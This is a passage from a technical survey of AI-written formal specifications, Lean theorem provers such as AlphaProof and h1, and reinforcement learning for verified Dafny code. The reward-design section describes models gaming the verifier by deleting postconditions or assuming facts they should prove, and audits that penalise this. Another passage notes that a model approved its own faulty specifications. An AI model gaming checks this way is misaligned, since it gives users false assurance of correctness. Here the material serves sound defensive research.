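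These results are modest, since even the trained model's specifications accepted about three quarters of the wrong outputs. The method also treats the program as correct by definition. If Max ignored the last element of every array, the tests would favor a specification that described the bug.

To measure how many errors such examples miss, Wang and colleagues made 943 small changes to specifications they had already proved equivalent to a reference. Their tests caught 81.8% of the changes, including 334 of the 415 that weakened a postcondition. In one case, the tests missed the deletion of the precondition `N > 0` because every invalid input in the test set also had an array of the wrong length, so the remaining preconditions still excluded all of them. A good negative test therefore breaks only one requirement.

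### Comparing a specification with code or a reference

A verifier can also search for a wrong output that the specification allows, over all inputs at once. Zeng and colleagues do this by checking whether the specification implies the code's behavior, in addition to the usual check that the code satisfies the specification. Their example is a function that returns the larger of two integers, `a` and `b`, with a postcondition that says only that the result is at least `a`. In simplified form, the extra check is:

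```
y := *;                    // take any integer
assume y >= a;             // suppose it meets the postcondition
var result := Max(a, b);   // find what the code returns
assert result == y;        // try to prove that they are equal
```

The last line fails because the specification allows `y` to be 3 when `a` is 2 and `b` is 5, while the code returns 5. When such a proof succeeds, the specification allows only the results that the code returns.

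Zeng and colleagues applied this test to existing Dafny benchmarks. It succeeded for 76.22% of the examples in DafnySynthesis, 61.29% in CloverBench and 43.09% in DafnyBench, whose makers had not aimed for complete specifications. Earlier reviewers had found faults in 10% of 50 expert-written examples in DafnySynthesis, and Zeng and colleagues found faults in another 18%.

Their own benchmark has 2,389 problems, most of them adapted from the programming site LeetCode. For a subset of newly invented problems, models had to write both the code and the specification from an English description. GPT-5 did best, producing code that matched its specification for 2.65% of problems within four attempts. That figure describes the models of 2025. A more lasting finding is that many of the matching pairs solved a simplified version of the problem, which shows that code can match its specification even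 when both depart from the request.

Testing for equivalence can also be too strict. If a search may return any matching position, a good specification allows several answers while the code returns only one, so the test fails even though both are correct.

Where a trusted reference specification exists, the verifier can compare the new one with it directly. Wang and colleagues ask Verus to prove four statements:

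1. Every input that the reference accepts, the new precondition also accepts.
2. Every output that the new postcondition allows, the reference also allows.
3. Every input that the new precondition accepts, the reference also accepts.
4. Every output that the reference allows, the new postcondition also allows.

If the first two hold, any program that meets the new specification also meets the reference. If all four hold, the two specifications are equivalent.

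The team had five models write specifications and proofs for 762 Rust tasks, using several prompting systems. Of the 7,081 results that Verus accepted, 42.3% passed the comparison with the reference specification, the example tests and the check for vacuous specifications. About 24% had a concrete counterexample or were provably vacuous. Another 29% failed only because Verus could not complete a proof in the comparison, and some of those specifications may be fine. Passing all the example tests was weak evidence that a specification matched the reference, because Verus could prove equivalence for only 63.2% of the specifications that did.

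The reference itself may be wrong, as with `min_array`. Wang and colleagues picked out 61 suspicious references and judged 36 of them likely defective. That proportion can't be applied to all 762 references, because they chose the 61 for seeming suspicious.

A weak reference also limits what a model can learn from it. Huang and colleagues describe `findItem`, a method that reports whether a list contains an item with a given name. The reference requires that a matching item exist whenever the method returns true, but it does not restrict when the method may return false, so a method that always returned false would satisfy it. The reference excluded two of eight wrong outputs. A model trained to match or exceed references added a clause about the first item in the list, which earned it full marks but excluded only five. The model trained on wrong outputs wrote that the result is true if and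 only if a matching item exists, which excluded all eight.

### Having people read the specification

*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) makes an argument for mathematics similar to Kleppmann's for software. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is too long for most people to audit, but the theorem fits on one line. If Lean checks the proof, a person needs to check only that the Lean statement, with its definitions and assumptions, matches the theorem. Miranda warns that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof. The same risk arises when models translate mathematics into Lean.

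People can still misjudge a short statement. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether sets of formal rules would keep a player safe and let it finish its task in a simple game of capture the flag. Their answers were right 45% of the time on average. They leaned towards approval, which made them worse at spotting faulty rules, and those who knew formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence. The rules used a logic about events over time, so the result may not carry over to a specification as short as Max's, but it is still a reason not to treat a reviewer's approval as proof that a specification is correct.

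Reviewers' opinions of a specification are even weaker evidence. In a user study for *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students trained in a specification language rated model-written specifications about as highly as the reference ones, for clarity and for how well they captured what the program does. The ratings cannot show whether the students would have noticed a missing clause.

*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed human review of model-written specifications. VeriFast is a verifier that is particularly good at checking how C programs use memory. The team gave three models 303 C functions and described each function's intended behavior in three separate ways: in English, in formal conditions, and in more detailed formal conditions. This produced 2,727 outputs. At least two researchers then compared each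 function's contract (its preconditions and postconditions) with the original description.

They judged 87% of the contracts equivalent to the description, 5% stronger, 4% weaker and 3% otherwise different. VeriFast accepted only 31.4% of the functions, so these models were much better at preserving the meaning than at completing the proof. But in two thirds of cases the model had started with a formal contract and mainly had to keep it unchanged. When it started from English, 71% of the contracts were equivalent and 13% were weaker. All but two of the weakened contracts came from English descriptions.

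The trained reviewers often disagreed with one another about whether a contract matched its description, too. On a standard scale of agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.38. Fan and colleagues attribute many of these conflicts to ambiguous English.

The description may also leave out too much. One of the functions, `append_tail`, adds a value to the end of a linked list. Its contract requires an acyclic list as input and guarantees an acyclic list as output, so a function that returned the original list unchanged would meet it. The contract is reasonable if the aim is to rule out memory errors, but a user who took "verified" to mean that the function adds the value would be mistaken.

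### The specification gap

Examples, code, references and reviewers can all expose errors in a specification, but none can prove that it captures what people need. Such a proof would require a formal statement of that need, which would be another specification open to the same doubt. Whether Max should return −1 for an empty array, report an error or refuse the input depends on the software around it, so no theorem about Max can decide that. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, concludes that only the user can say whether a specification is correct, and regards validating specifications as the main bottleneck in formalizing what users want.

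AI can help the user check whether a specification says enough. According to Lahiri, early research shows that models can write useful specifications and that developers catch more bugs when they work through a specification interactively. For example, a tool could ask the user whether Max may return 10 for [2, 5, 3]. The user can answer without knowing Dafny, and the answer reveals the missing clause. Models can generate many such questions, as they did for Huang and colleagues. Comparing specifications from several models can also expose a gap, as happened with `min_array`.

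It also helps to translate the formal specification back into English for the user to read. Zeng and colleagues had Grok 4 do this, and Claude 4, also a language model, judged 82.98% of the translations faithful. The remaining one in six or so could mislead a reader who saw only the English.

Critics object that all this only moves the problem. *The Specification Spectrum* argues that a full formal specification of a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the application. Whoever writes it has to get everything right, and everyone else has to trust them. If one model writes the specification, the code and the English summary, the same misunderstanding can appear in all three, and comparing them won't reveal it. Having the same model review its work is not a reliable safeguard. When Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3 Codex to judge its own specifications, it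 approved 49 of 191 that their tests had shown to be wrong.

The objection is strongest for large applications and for specifications that nobody has tested independently. The two clauses that specify a method like Max are much easier to trust than a program, and anyone can test them with a few arrays. The Codeforces tests were effective partly because competitors wrote them without seeing the specifications. A team that uses AI to write specifications can do the same by having someone who has seen only the original request choose the wrong answers that the specification should reject.

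## How to train a theorem prover against a proof checker

In mathematics, the specification is the statement of the theorem. A person can check one statement by hand, but a large training run needs millions, and people have written comparatively few in Lean. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof got around this shortage by having a language model translate problems from natural language into Lean. Hubert and colleagues published its method in detail, so it is a good example of what a proof checker adds to training.

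### Making the training problems

Autoformalization is the machine translation of informal problems into formal statements. Hubert and colleagues built a translator by having experts write Lean versions of about 2,500 problems and fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Pro on them. The translator then generated new versions of problems that already had an expert version. A copy of AlphaProof with limited compute tried to prove each new version equivalent to the expert's, and the translations it proved equivalent were added to the training data. The training set eventually grew to about 70,000 examples.

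The finished translator turned about one million problems into AlphaProof's 80 million training statements. It wrote many versions of each problem, which made it more likely that at least one was correct. On a test of 50 Olympiad problems, a single translation was correct 60% of the time. The rate was 81% in algebra but 33% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. The translation took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is a Google chip for AI), more than the main training run that followed.

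### Searching for a proof

AlphaProof builds a proof one tactic at a time. Suppose the task is to prove that n² + n is even for every natural number n. Lean displays the known facts, then the symbol ⊢, then the goal. One sensible tactic treats even and odd values of n separately, which replaces the goal with two subgoals:

```
start         n : ℕ                 ⊢ Even (n * n + n)

tactic        rcases Nat.even_or_odd n with h | h

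subgoal 1     n : ℕ, h : Even n     ⊢ Even (n * n + n)
subgoal 2     n : ℕ, h : Odd n      ⊢ Even (n * n + n)
```

A neural network with 3 billion parameters takes the current proof state as input. It outputs a policy, which is a list of tactics worth trying, and a value, which estimates how many more tactics the proof needs. Before reinforcement learning, the network trained on 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and then on 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib.

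The network guides a tree search adapted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess and Go. At each new state, the search samples six tactics, runs them in Lean and discards the ones that fail. To decide where to continue, it gives each tactic *a* in state *s* the score

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c*(*s*) · π(*a* | *s*)^(1/τ) · √(visits to all tactics in *s*) / (visits to *a* + 1)

*Q* is 0.99^(*n*−1), where *n* is the estimated number of remaining tactics. It equals 1 when one tactic remains and about 0.91 when ten remain. The rest of the formula is a bonus for tactics that the search has rarely tried, scaled by *c*(*s*). The bonus also depends on π, the probability the policy assigns to the tactic. But Hubert and colleagues set τ to 200, which makes these probabilities nearly equal across tactics, so the policy matters mainly because it determines which tactics enter the tree.

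When a tactic produces several subgoals, the prover must prove all of them. The search therefore concentrates on the one that looks hardest, since proving the easier ones is wasted effort if the hardest has no proof.

### Learning from proofs and disproofs

AlphaProof's reward is −1 for every tactic, so a shorter proof has a higher total reward. After a split, only the longest branch counts. If the even case above takes one more tactic and the odd case takes three, the total is −4, with −1 for the split and −3 for the odd case. Counting every tactic would give −5. Hubert and colleagues note that counting only the longest branch encourages splits into subgoals of similar difficulty.

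The prover receives this reward at every step, but the reward doesn't distinguish useful tactics from pointless ones, because both score −1. Information about progress comes mostly from the value estimate, which is a learned prediction and can be wrong. Lean runs each tactic, rejects the invalid ones and confirms the finished proof.

Each accepted proof supplies a list of states and the tactic that worked in each, and the policy network trains to reproduce those tactics. Failed attempts have no effect on the network, whereas GRPO makes them less likely when their group also contains successes.

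A system that learns only from successful attempts needs a steady supply of them. Half of AlphaProof's attempts aim to disprove the statement, so false statements can produce successes too. A scheduling program also chooses problems based on the results of past attempts. According to Hubert and colleagues, new problems and those with mixed results get full weight, problems still unsolved after many attempts get a tenth of full weight, and problems that AlphaProof reliably proves get a thousandth. Problems also get a larger search budget after failed attempts. These methods reduce the waste that occurs with GRPO on very hard and very easy problems.

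The main run took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 TPUs for 20 days. The final version solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 search steps. Earlier versions could not reach that rate even with far more search. Hubert and colleagues had filtered the training curriculum to remove documents that closely resembled the test problems, and had removed all Lean code from the initial training text, so memorization is an unlikely explanation for the improvement.

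### What a wrong translation is good for

Suppose an exercise asks for a proof that (a − b) + b = a, and the translator makes `a` and `b` natural numbers. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and 2 − 3 + 3 is 3. The translated statement is false, and Lean accepts a short disproof:

```
intended         ∀ a b : Int, a - b + b = a
mistranslated    ∀ a b : Nat, a - b + b = a

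theorem disproof : ¬ ∀ a b : Nat, a - b + b = a :=
  fun h => absurd (h 2 3) (by decide)       -- try a = 2, b = 3
```

This is fine as training material, because the disproof is correct mathematics and teaches a model a valid way to refute a claim. The reward depends only on whether the proof fits the Lean statement, not on what the exercise originally said. Hubert and colleagues make this argument for using every translation, faithful or not. Many bad translations are too easy to teach much, but the scheduler soon stops spending time on them.

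The same disproof is worthless as a certificate, because the original exercise is true. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) reports a research-level case in which its prover disproved the Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture in Formal Conjectures, a public collection of research problems. The conjecture itself was proved years ago, but the Lean version had left out the condition that the space be Hausdorff, meaning that any two distinct points have non-overlapping neighborhoods. The disproof was useful only because it exposed this error.

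Translation errors that make a problem too easy are more dangerous than those that make it too hard, because the resulting proof looks like a success. If a translator is right 60% of the time, two in five Olympiad proofs would address the wrong problem. For the Olympiad itself, DeepMind had experts translate the problems by hand.

### Training on variants of a single problem

When a long search fails to solve a problem, AlphaProof continues to train on that problem, which Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning. Gemini writes variants of the problem, including simpler cases, generalizations, analogies and possible lemmas. It then builds more variants from the promising ones, for up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands. A specialist copy of AlphaProof then trains on the original problem and its variants.

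A proof checker makes this possible because nobody needs to know the solutions to the variants, or even which of them are true. The method's gains were large but expensive:

| Average compute per problem | Past Olympiad problems solved | Held-out Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days of training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
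| 500 TPU-days of training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The Putnam is an undergraduate competition, and the Olympiad problems exclude geometry. The search in the last row uses a thousand times as much compute as the 12-hour search. For the 189 Putnam problems, that is about 94,500 TPU-days, more than AlphaProof's entire main training run. Even at the highest budget, AlphaProof solved only 20.3% of the Olympiad combinatorics problems, compared with 72.6% in algebra and 75.7% in number theory.

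### The 2024 Olympiad

DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the International Mathematical Olympiad of July 2024, with the main training frozen before the problems came out. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, two in algebra and one in number theory, including the hardest of the contest, which only five human contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving its formal version, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, graded the four solutions and gave each full marks, for a total of 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

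Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaProof needed two to three days of training on variants for each of its three problems.

AlphaProof also had help from Gemini, which worked informally. All three problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, and Gemini supplied 500 candidate answers to each. AlphaProof then tried to disprove the wrong ones, searching for ten minutes per candidate. It eliminated 99% and 98% of them on two problems but only 7% on the hardest.

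Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that few academic groups could afford this kind of training, and that spending days on one problem is impractical. They also note that competition problems draw on a fixed stock of concepts, whereas research often requires new ones. The dependence on existing concepts was a problem in geometry, where Mathlib lacked so much of the necessary vocabulary that many Olympiad problems were impractical even to state.

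### Other recipes for training a prover

AlphaProof's policy update is an elaborate form of an older method, expert iteration, in which a model attempts to prove many theorems and then trains on the proofs that the checker accepts. OpenAI's GPT-f used this method and solved 36.6% of miniF2F, a set of high-school competition problems. AlphaProof eventually solved 99.6% of a corrected version, using tree search and much more compute. The first Goedel-Prover, an open model from Princeton, also used expert iteration.

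In whole-proof generation, the model writes a complete proof without tree search, Lean checks it, and the model uses any error messages to repair it. Hubert and colleagues credit a 2023 system called Baldur with pioneering the approach, and Goedel-Prover-V2 adds training in self-correction. Whole-proof generation is simpler to build than tree search because it works with an ordinary language model and doesn't require saving and restoring thousands of intermediate Lean states. But one bad line makes the whole proof fail, so how the model repairs errors matters.

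Moalla and colleagues compared two systems that repair proofs differently. AxProverBase rewrites the entire proof after each round of feedback. Their own system, h1, lets the model make small edits to a file and see Lean's response after each one. With the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a limit of $20 per problem, AxProverBase solved 18 of 100 Putnam problems and h1 solved 69. Some of the gap comes from invalid library imports, which caused 42% of AxProverBase's failed compilations and which h1 makes impossible.

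Splitting the theorem into lemmas makes failures smaller. For the earlier example, a model might write this sketch:

```
theorem example_even (n : ℕ) : Even (n * n + n) := by
  have lemma1 : n * n + n = n * (n + 1) := by sorry
  have lemma2 : Even (n * (n + 1)) := by sorry
  rw [lemma1]
  exact lemma2
```

`sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean can confirm that the theorem follows from the two lemmas before either is proved, and a prover can then work on each lemma separately. If an attempt at one lemma fails, the prover keeps its other work. However, a lemma in the sketch may be false or no easier to prove than the theorem.

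DeepSeek-Prover-V2 combines this kind of splitting with reinforcement learning, and ByteDance's Seed-Prover and Harmonic's Aristotle also use lemmas. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 88.9% of miniF2F but only 5.3% of AlphaProof's held-out Putnam problems, and some of its reported proofs were invalid. Seed-Prover 1.5 did much better on Putnam problems, solving 87.9% according to Wizwand's *theorem proving*.

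### The strongest provers of late 2026

PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam problems stated in Lean, went from nearly impossible to fully solved in about two years. When the benchmark came out in July 2024, Tsoukalas (2024) reported that no method tried could solve more than one problem. G-Research's *The Three Horsemen* found 213 proofs with simple agent recipes in late 2025. Aleph Prover, from the company Logical Intelligence, had already solved many more by then.

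| Date | Solved in Lean | System |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 1 of 640 | Any method tried |
| November 2025 | 500 of 660 | Aleph Prover |
| January 2026 | 668 of 672 | Aleph Prover |
| September 2026 | 672 of 672 | Five systems |

The last row comes from *Numina Fuse* (2026). The benchmark no longer separates the best provers by score, but they still differ in how much time and money they use. On its complete run, Aleph used about 18 lemmas, six hours and $74 per problem, according to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover*.

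Moalla and colleagues asked whether this specialized machinery is still necessary. Their h1 gives a general model a Lean file, error messages, tools for searching Mathlib and repeated chances to continue. It doesn't tell the model to plan, write lemmas or search a tree. With GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 PutnamBench problems in one run each. Further attempts solved the last two, at an average cost of about $18 per problem across the benchmark. With GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 proved all six problems of the 2026 Olympiad for about $8 each. The contest took place after the model's release, so the model could not have seen the solutions in training.

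Comparisons with the same underlying model are more informative, because they separate the effect of the machinery from that of a better model:

| Test and model | Specialized system | h1 |
|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench, DeepSeek V4 Flash | Goedel-Architect: 597 solved, $1.47 per problem | 598 solved, $1.08 per problem |
| Five open Erdős problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro | AlphaProof Nexus: 76% success, $317 per success | 82.5% success, $121 per success |
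| 23 graduate-level theorems, Claude Opus 4.7 | MerLean: 10 solved, $118 per solved theorem | 9 solved, $44 per solved theorem |

Goedel-Architect, a successor to the Goedel-Prover models, plans a set of lemmas and assigns an agent to each. Its result is the best of four runs, while h1's comes from a single run. These results suggest that a strong model can now decide when to split a theorem. There are a few exceptions. For example, AlphaProof Nexus also solved a sixth Erdős problem, on which all 16 of h1's attempts ended in Lean timeouts.

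Provers still have room to improve on harder tests. GPT-5.6 Sol in h1 solved 78 of 100 research conjectures that already had informal solutions, and 14 of the 23 graduate-level theorems. Lean also publishes a leaderboard of difficult theorems, most of which mathematicians have already proved on paper. Axiom Prover leads it with 264 solved, including the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture. Aristotle's position there understates its ability because, according to Lean, the curator usually left out problems that Aristotle could solve in a single query.

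### Does the training need a proof checker?

A prover can solve Olympiad problems without using a formal language. Google's Gemini Deep Think and an OpenAI system reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad, as *AlphaProof at the IMO* recounts, and both wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Harmonic's Aristotle proved five of the same contest's six problems in Lean, according to Kumar (2026), in *When AI Learned to Prove*. A computer could check the Lean proofs without the human graders that the informal proofs needed.

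This doesn't settle whether formal reward helped train the informal systems, since a model can be trained on feedback from Lean and then write in English. Moalla and colleagues had success with general models in Lean, but they describe most frontier models as black boxes, so it is also unclear whether formal reward helped train those models. Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's skill may come from verifier reward that OpenAI has not described.

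Experiments with h1 measured the value of Lean's feedback while a model works. On FATE-X, a set of 100 advanced algebra problems, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63 in the standard version of Claude Code, a general coding agent. It solved 73 with h1's prompt and Lean tools, and 83 in h1 itself, whose loop doesn't let the model stop after a rejected proof. The model's weights didn't change, so none of this improvement came from training.

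Comparing AlphaProof with general models indirectly tests the value of training a specialized prover. AlphaProof solved 50 of the 100 research conjectures with known solutions. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive general model, matched that number in h1 at less than $0.30 per problem and solved 64 with a larger budget. AlphaProof Nexus, which combines AlphaProof with language models, solved nine open Erdős problems, according to The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026). Yet its developers found that a simple agent without AlphaProof could do as well for less money if it had enough attempts. By 2026, a prover trained specifically on Lean was no longer necessary for strong results. But DeepSeek V4 Flash is a newer and quite different model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of formal reward.

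AI's largest mathematical results of 2026 used Lean in different ways. For the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, AI agents found the proof before it was formalized in Lean. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents found it after some 88 hours. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to formalize and check it in Lean. OpenAI's account covers the agents' organization and tools but not the rewards used in their training. Lean's clear contribution was confidence in the result, since it had confirmed the proof before any person had completely checked the 166-page paper, as Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reported.

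It is becoming common for AI results in mathematics to come with Lean proofs. Cook (2026) notes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that several other conjectures AI recently settled also had them. For one set of ten results, a reader checking the translation has twelve formal statements to read instead of 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. Anthropic reports that when Claude found a new result about the zeros of the zeta function, two mathematicians examined the argument while Claude and another member of staff formalized it.

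The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 depended on Lean much more heavily. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that he suggested directions and Claude developed arguments. The proof exists only as Lean code, as Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*. At about 17 million lines, it is too long for anyone to read. Lean's developers announced their "full confidence" in it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. A model that can write so much correct Lean has plainly learned the language well, but these accounts do not explain how Anthropic trained it.

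The strongest direct evidence for formal reward is still AlphaProof's improvement during training, which shows that such reward can work on a large scale. It is less clear whether other rewards would have worked as well. A lab that trains on informal proofs needs a person or another model to grade them, and both make mistakes that a proof checker does not. Good graders were evidently enough for Olympiad solutions of a page or two. They are a much less promising source of reward for proofs that no person can read, where a proof checker may be difficult to replace.

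## How to train a model to write verified code

A model can learn to write verified code much as AlphaProof learned to prove theorems, by training on attempts that a verifier has checked. But code is harder than mathematics because there is less material to learn from and the model has to write both a program and its proof.

*Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) found only about 1,200 usable samples of Dafny code in public sources after cleaning. AlphaProof, by comparison, started with 300,000 steps from human proofs. New material is slow to write by hand. *Re:Form* cites a project in which two computer scientists took about 220 hours to specify 50 beginner-level programs. Mathematics problems usually come with a precise statement that a model can translate, but most programs don't.

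The model also has to make the program and its proof fit together, whereas a theorem prover given a fixed statement only has to get the proof right. If the model changes `Find` to search from right to left, for example, it must replace the invariant about earlier positions with one about later positions. When Dafny rejects an attempt, the model has to work out whether the code is wrong or is correct but lacks an invariant.

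### From a task to an update

In an October 2026 paper, Ma and colleagues make training tasks by removing parts of verified programs. In code generation, the model gets a specification and writes the code and its proof annotations. In annotation repair, it also gets correct code and only has to restore the annotations. In both tasks, the model must return the specification unchanged. For `Find`, annotation repair would remove the two invariants, and code generation would remove the whole body.

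DafnyBench supplied 626 code generation tasks for training and 124 for testing, and SWE-Proof supplied 391 and 109. Each SWE-Proof task pairs a reported issue in a Python project with a specification of how the code should behave after a fix. The model must write a small Python program that meets the specification, and Nagini, a verifier for Python, checks it. This program does not change the project itself, but in a separate experiment the model also had to write a working patch.

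One attempt at a task is called an episode:

1. The model reads the task and has up to 20 turns to solve it.
2. On each turn it can run the verifier, run its program on an input, check that it has kept the specification intact, or submit.
3. The environment scores each submission and returns the score with the verifier's error messages. The model can revise and submit again, and only its best submission counts.
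4. Several episodes on the same task form a group (eight for the largest model). GRPO turns their scores into one advantage per episode, and the update applies it to everything the model wrote in that episode.

Ma and colleagues also tried the older method of training a second network to predict the score. The training reward rose, but performance on the test tasks fell. The second network had learned to predict the penalties for cheating, which are easy to recognize, but its predictions depended little on how much of the proof was complete.

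For the largest model, one training step took about an hour on 32 A100 GPUs, and a full run took about a week. Updating the weights took just over half of that time, and generating text took about a third. The verifier was therefore not the bottleneck, even though it checked every submission.

### A reward with partial credit

With a binary (all-or-nothing) reward, a group of failures teaches the model nothing. Ma and colleagues instead score a failed program by the share of proof obligations it discharges. In code generation, they first run the verifier on the task with the implementation removed. This gives the number of obligations in each category, N, before the model has written anything. They then count the failures, e, that the verifier reports for a submission in each category:

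```
share discharged in one category:   r = max(0, N - e) / N
obligation ratio:                   Ω = (sum of w × r) / (sum of w)
```

The sums cover only the categories that occur in the task. The weights, w, depend on what the task is meant to teach:

| Category | Code generation | Annotation repair |
|---|---|---|
| Postconditions | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Preconditions | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Safety | 0.50 | 0.25 |
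| Invariants | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Termination | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In annotation repair, the code is already correct, so a postcondition fails only because an invariant is missing or wrong. Invariants therefore get the most weight in this task. Fixing N in advance prevents the model from earning extra credit by adding `invariant true` many times.

Suppose a code generation task has three postcondition obligations, two safety obligations and one termination obligation. The weights of these categories add up to 1.75. A program that fails one postcondition and the termination check discharges 2/3 of the first category, all of the second and none of the third:

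Ω = (1 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0) / 1.75 ≈ 0.67

The failed postcondition lowers the reward by 0.19, and the failed termination check lowers it by 0.14. Postconditions together have four times the weight of termination, but three obligations share that weight here, so each one counts only slightly more than the termination check.

The full score adds a bonus for a complete proof and subtracts penalties for cheating:

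```
score = Ω
        + 2   if the program verifies honestly
        - 1   if its specification differs from the original
        - 3   if it assumes something that it should prove
```

An automatic audit decides whether the penalties apply, because a model can get a program accepted by changing what it has to prove. For the task above, possible scores include:

| Submission | Ω | Score |
|---|---|---|
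| Full proof, specification intact | 1 | 3 |
| Honest attempt that fails one postcondition and termination | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Program that does not compile | 0 | 0 |
| Program that verifies only because the model deleted a postcondition | 1 | 0 |
| Program that verifies only because it assumes the missing facts | 1 | −2 |
| Program that does both | 1 | −3 |

An episode with no submission scores −1.5. Without that penalty, a model that usually scores near zero gains little by submitting, and Ma and colleagues saw models give up increasingly often during the first 20 steps. Resubmitting an unchanged program or wasting a turn subtracts 0.25 from the score.

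Annotation repair can also give partial credit through what Ma and colleagues call hidden probes, which are annotations from the reference proof that the model isn't shown. The model passes a probe if its own annotations are strong enough to prove it. For `Find`, one probe would be the claim that no earlier position holds `x`. A model that wrote only the invariant about the range of `i` would fail this probe.

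The probe has to be an assertion that Dafny checks separately. If Ma and colleagues inserted it as another loop invariant, Dafny could assume the probe when proving that the loop preserves it. In a trial with meaningless invariants, programs passed most probes inserted as invariants, but only about a third as many when the probes were separate assertions.

Code generation has no probes because the task provides no reference implementation or proof to take them from. Most annotation repair tasks also end up without probes, because Ma and colleagues discard the reference annotations that follow from the code and specification alone, which are about two thirds of those in DafnyBench.

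One logged episode shows how the partial credit works. The task was to annotate a method that reports whether a value occurs exactly once in an array. The model first annotated the counter as never exceeding 1, which is false if the value occurs twice, and scored 0.33. It then linked the counter to the method's answer and scored 0.67. The third attempt scored 1.0 but still had an unproved assertion. The fourth added the fact that the searched part of the array was now the whole array, which completed the proof and scored 3.0.

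Only the best submission counts, so the three lower scores did not affect that episode's reward. Partial credit matters for training when episodes never reach a full proof and GRPO has to rank the failures.

### What the training achieved

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters. On DafnyBench, they compared the graded reward with a binary reward and with supervised fine-tuning on the reference solutions. The table shows the verified rate of the largest model on the test tasks:

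| Training | Code generation | Annotation repair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1% | 67.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 53.2% | 60.9% |
| Binary reward | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Graded reward | 93.5% | 76.7% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the model worse. Ma and colleagues argue that the finished solutions it learned from do not show what to try after a failed attempt. The change in format may also have contributed, since the model trained on single answers and then had to work over many turns.

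On SWE-Proof, the graded reward raised the rate from 56.3% to 100% in code generation and from 3.1% to 68.8% in annotation repair. The model became much better at recovering from mistakes. Among programs whose first submission failed, the share it eventually verified rose from 27.6% early in the code generation run to 89.3% by the end.

On DafnyBench code generation, the four models with up to 14 billion parameters gained 8 to 13 points, compared with 27 for the largest model. The largest model also belongs to a newer Qwen generation, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

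These figures are somewhat too favorable, because Ma and colleagues tested each model on the held-out tasks every five steps and reported the checkpoint that did best on those same tasks. A run of 110 to 185 steps gives 22 to 37 chances to get a lucky result. If a model's true success rate were 90% and the results of 25 tests on 124 tasks varied independently, the best result would be around 95%. The real effect is probably smaller, since every test used the same tasks. Choosing the checkpoint on a separate validation set would have avoided the problem.

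Choosing a checkpoint this way cannot explain a rise from 66.1% to 93.5%. It also affects the comparison with the binary reward less, because Ma and colleagues chose the binary-reward checkpoint in the same way. But it makes small differences uninformative, such as the gap between 75.2% and 76.7% in annotation repair, which is two tasks out of 129.

The SWE-Proof results are also less certain because some of the reported success rates don't match the stated test set sizes. According to the paper, the test sets contain 109 code generation tasks and 58 repair tasks. No whole number of successes out of 109 gives 56.3%, and none out of 58 gives 3.1%. All the before-and-after rates would fit a set of 32 tasks. If the model did solve 32 out of 32, its true success rate could still be well below 100%, since a model with a true rate of 91% would solve them all about one time in 20.

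For comparison, Claude Opus 4.7, a general model from earlier in 2026, verified 97.6% of the DafnyBench code generation tasks and 95.4% of the repair tasks under the same rules. The training brought a fairly small open model close to this much stronger one at writing verified programs, but it remained well behind at completing proofs for existing code.

### A second model for the proof

A pair of models produced the 93.5% and 100% figures. Ma and colleagues first trained one copy on annotation repair and froze its weights. During code generation, this frozen copy replaced the annotations in each submission with its own and left the implementation unchanged. The environment scored both versions and kept the better score, so a bad replacement could not lower the result.

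In a separate run without the specialist, the verified rate was 88.7% on DafnyBench and 87.5% on SWE-Proof. The difference on DafnyBench is six tasks, which is small given only one run of each, but the run with the specialist led throughout training. In 165 of 1,589 episodes from that run's held-out tests, the main model's own program failed but the specialist's version verified.

The specialist has to be good enough to help, and one with 1.7 billion parameters made no clear difference. Having a specialist did not lead the main model to stop writing proofs itself. It wrote an average of 7.00 lines of proof per program with the specialist and 7.11 without it.

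### Transfer to other verifiers

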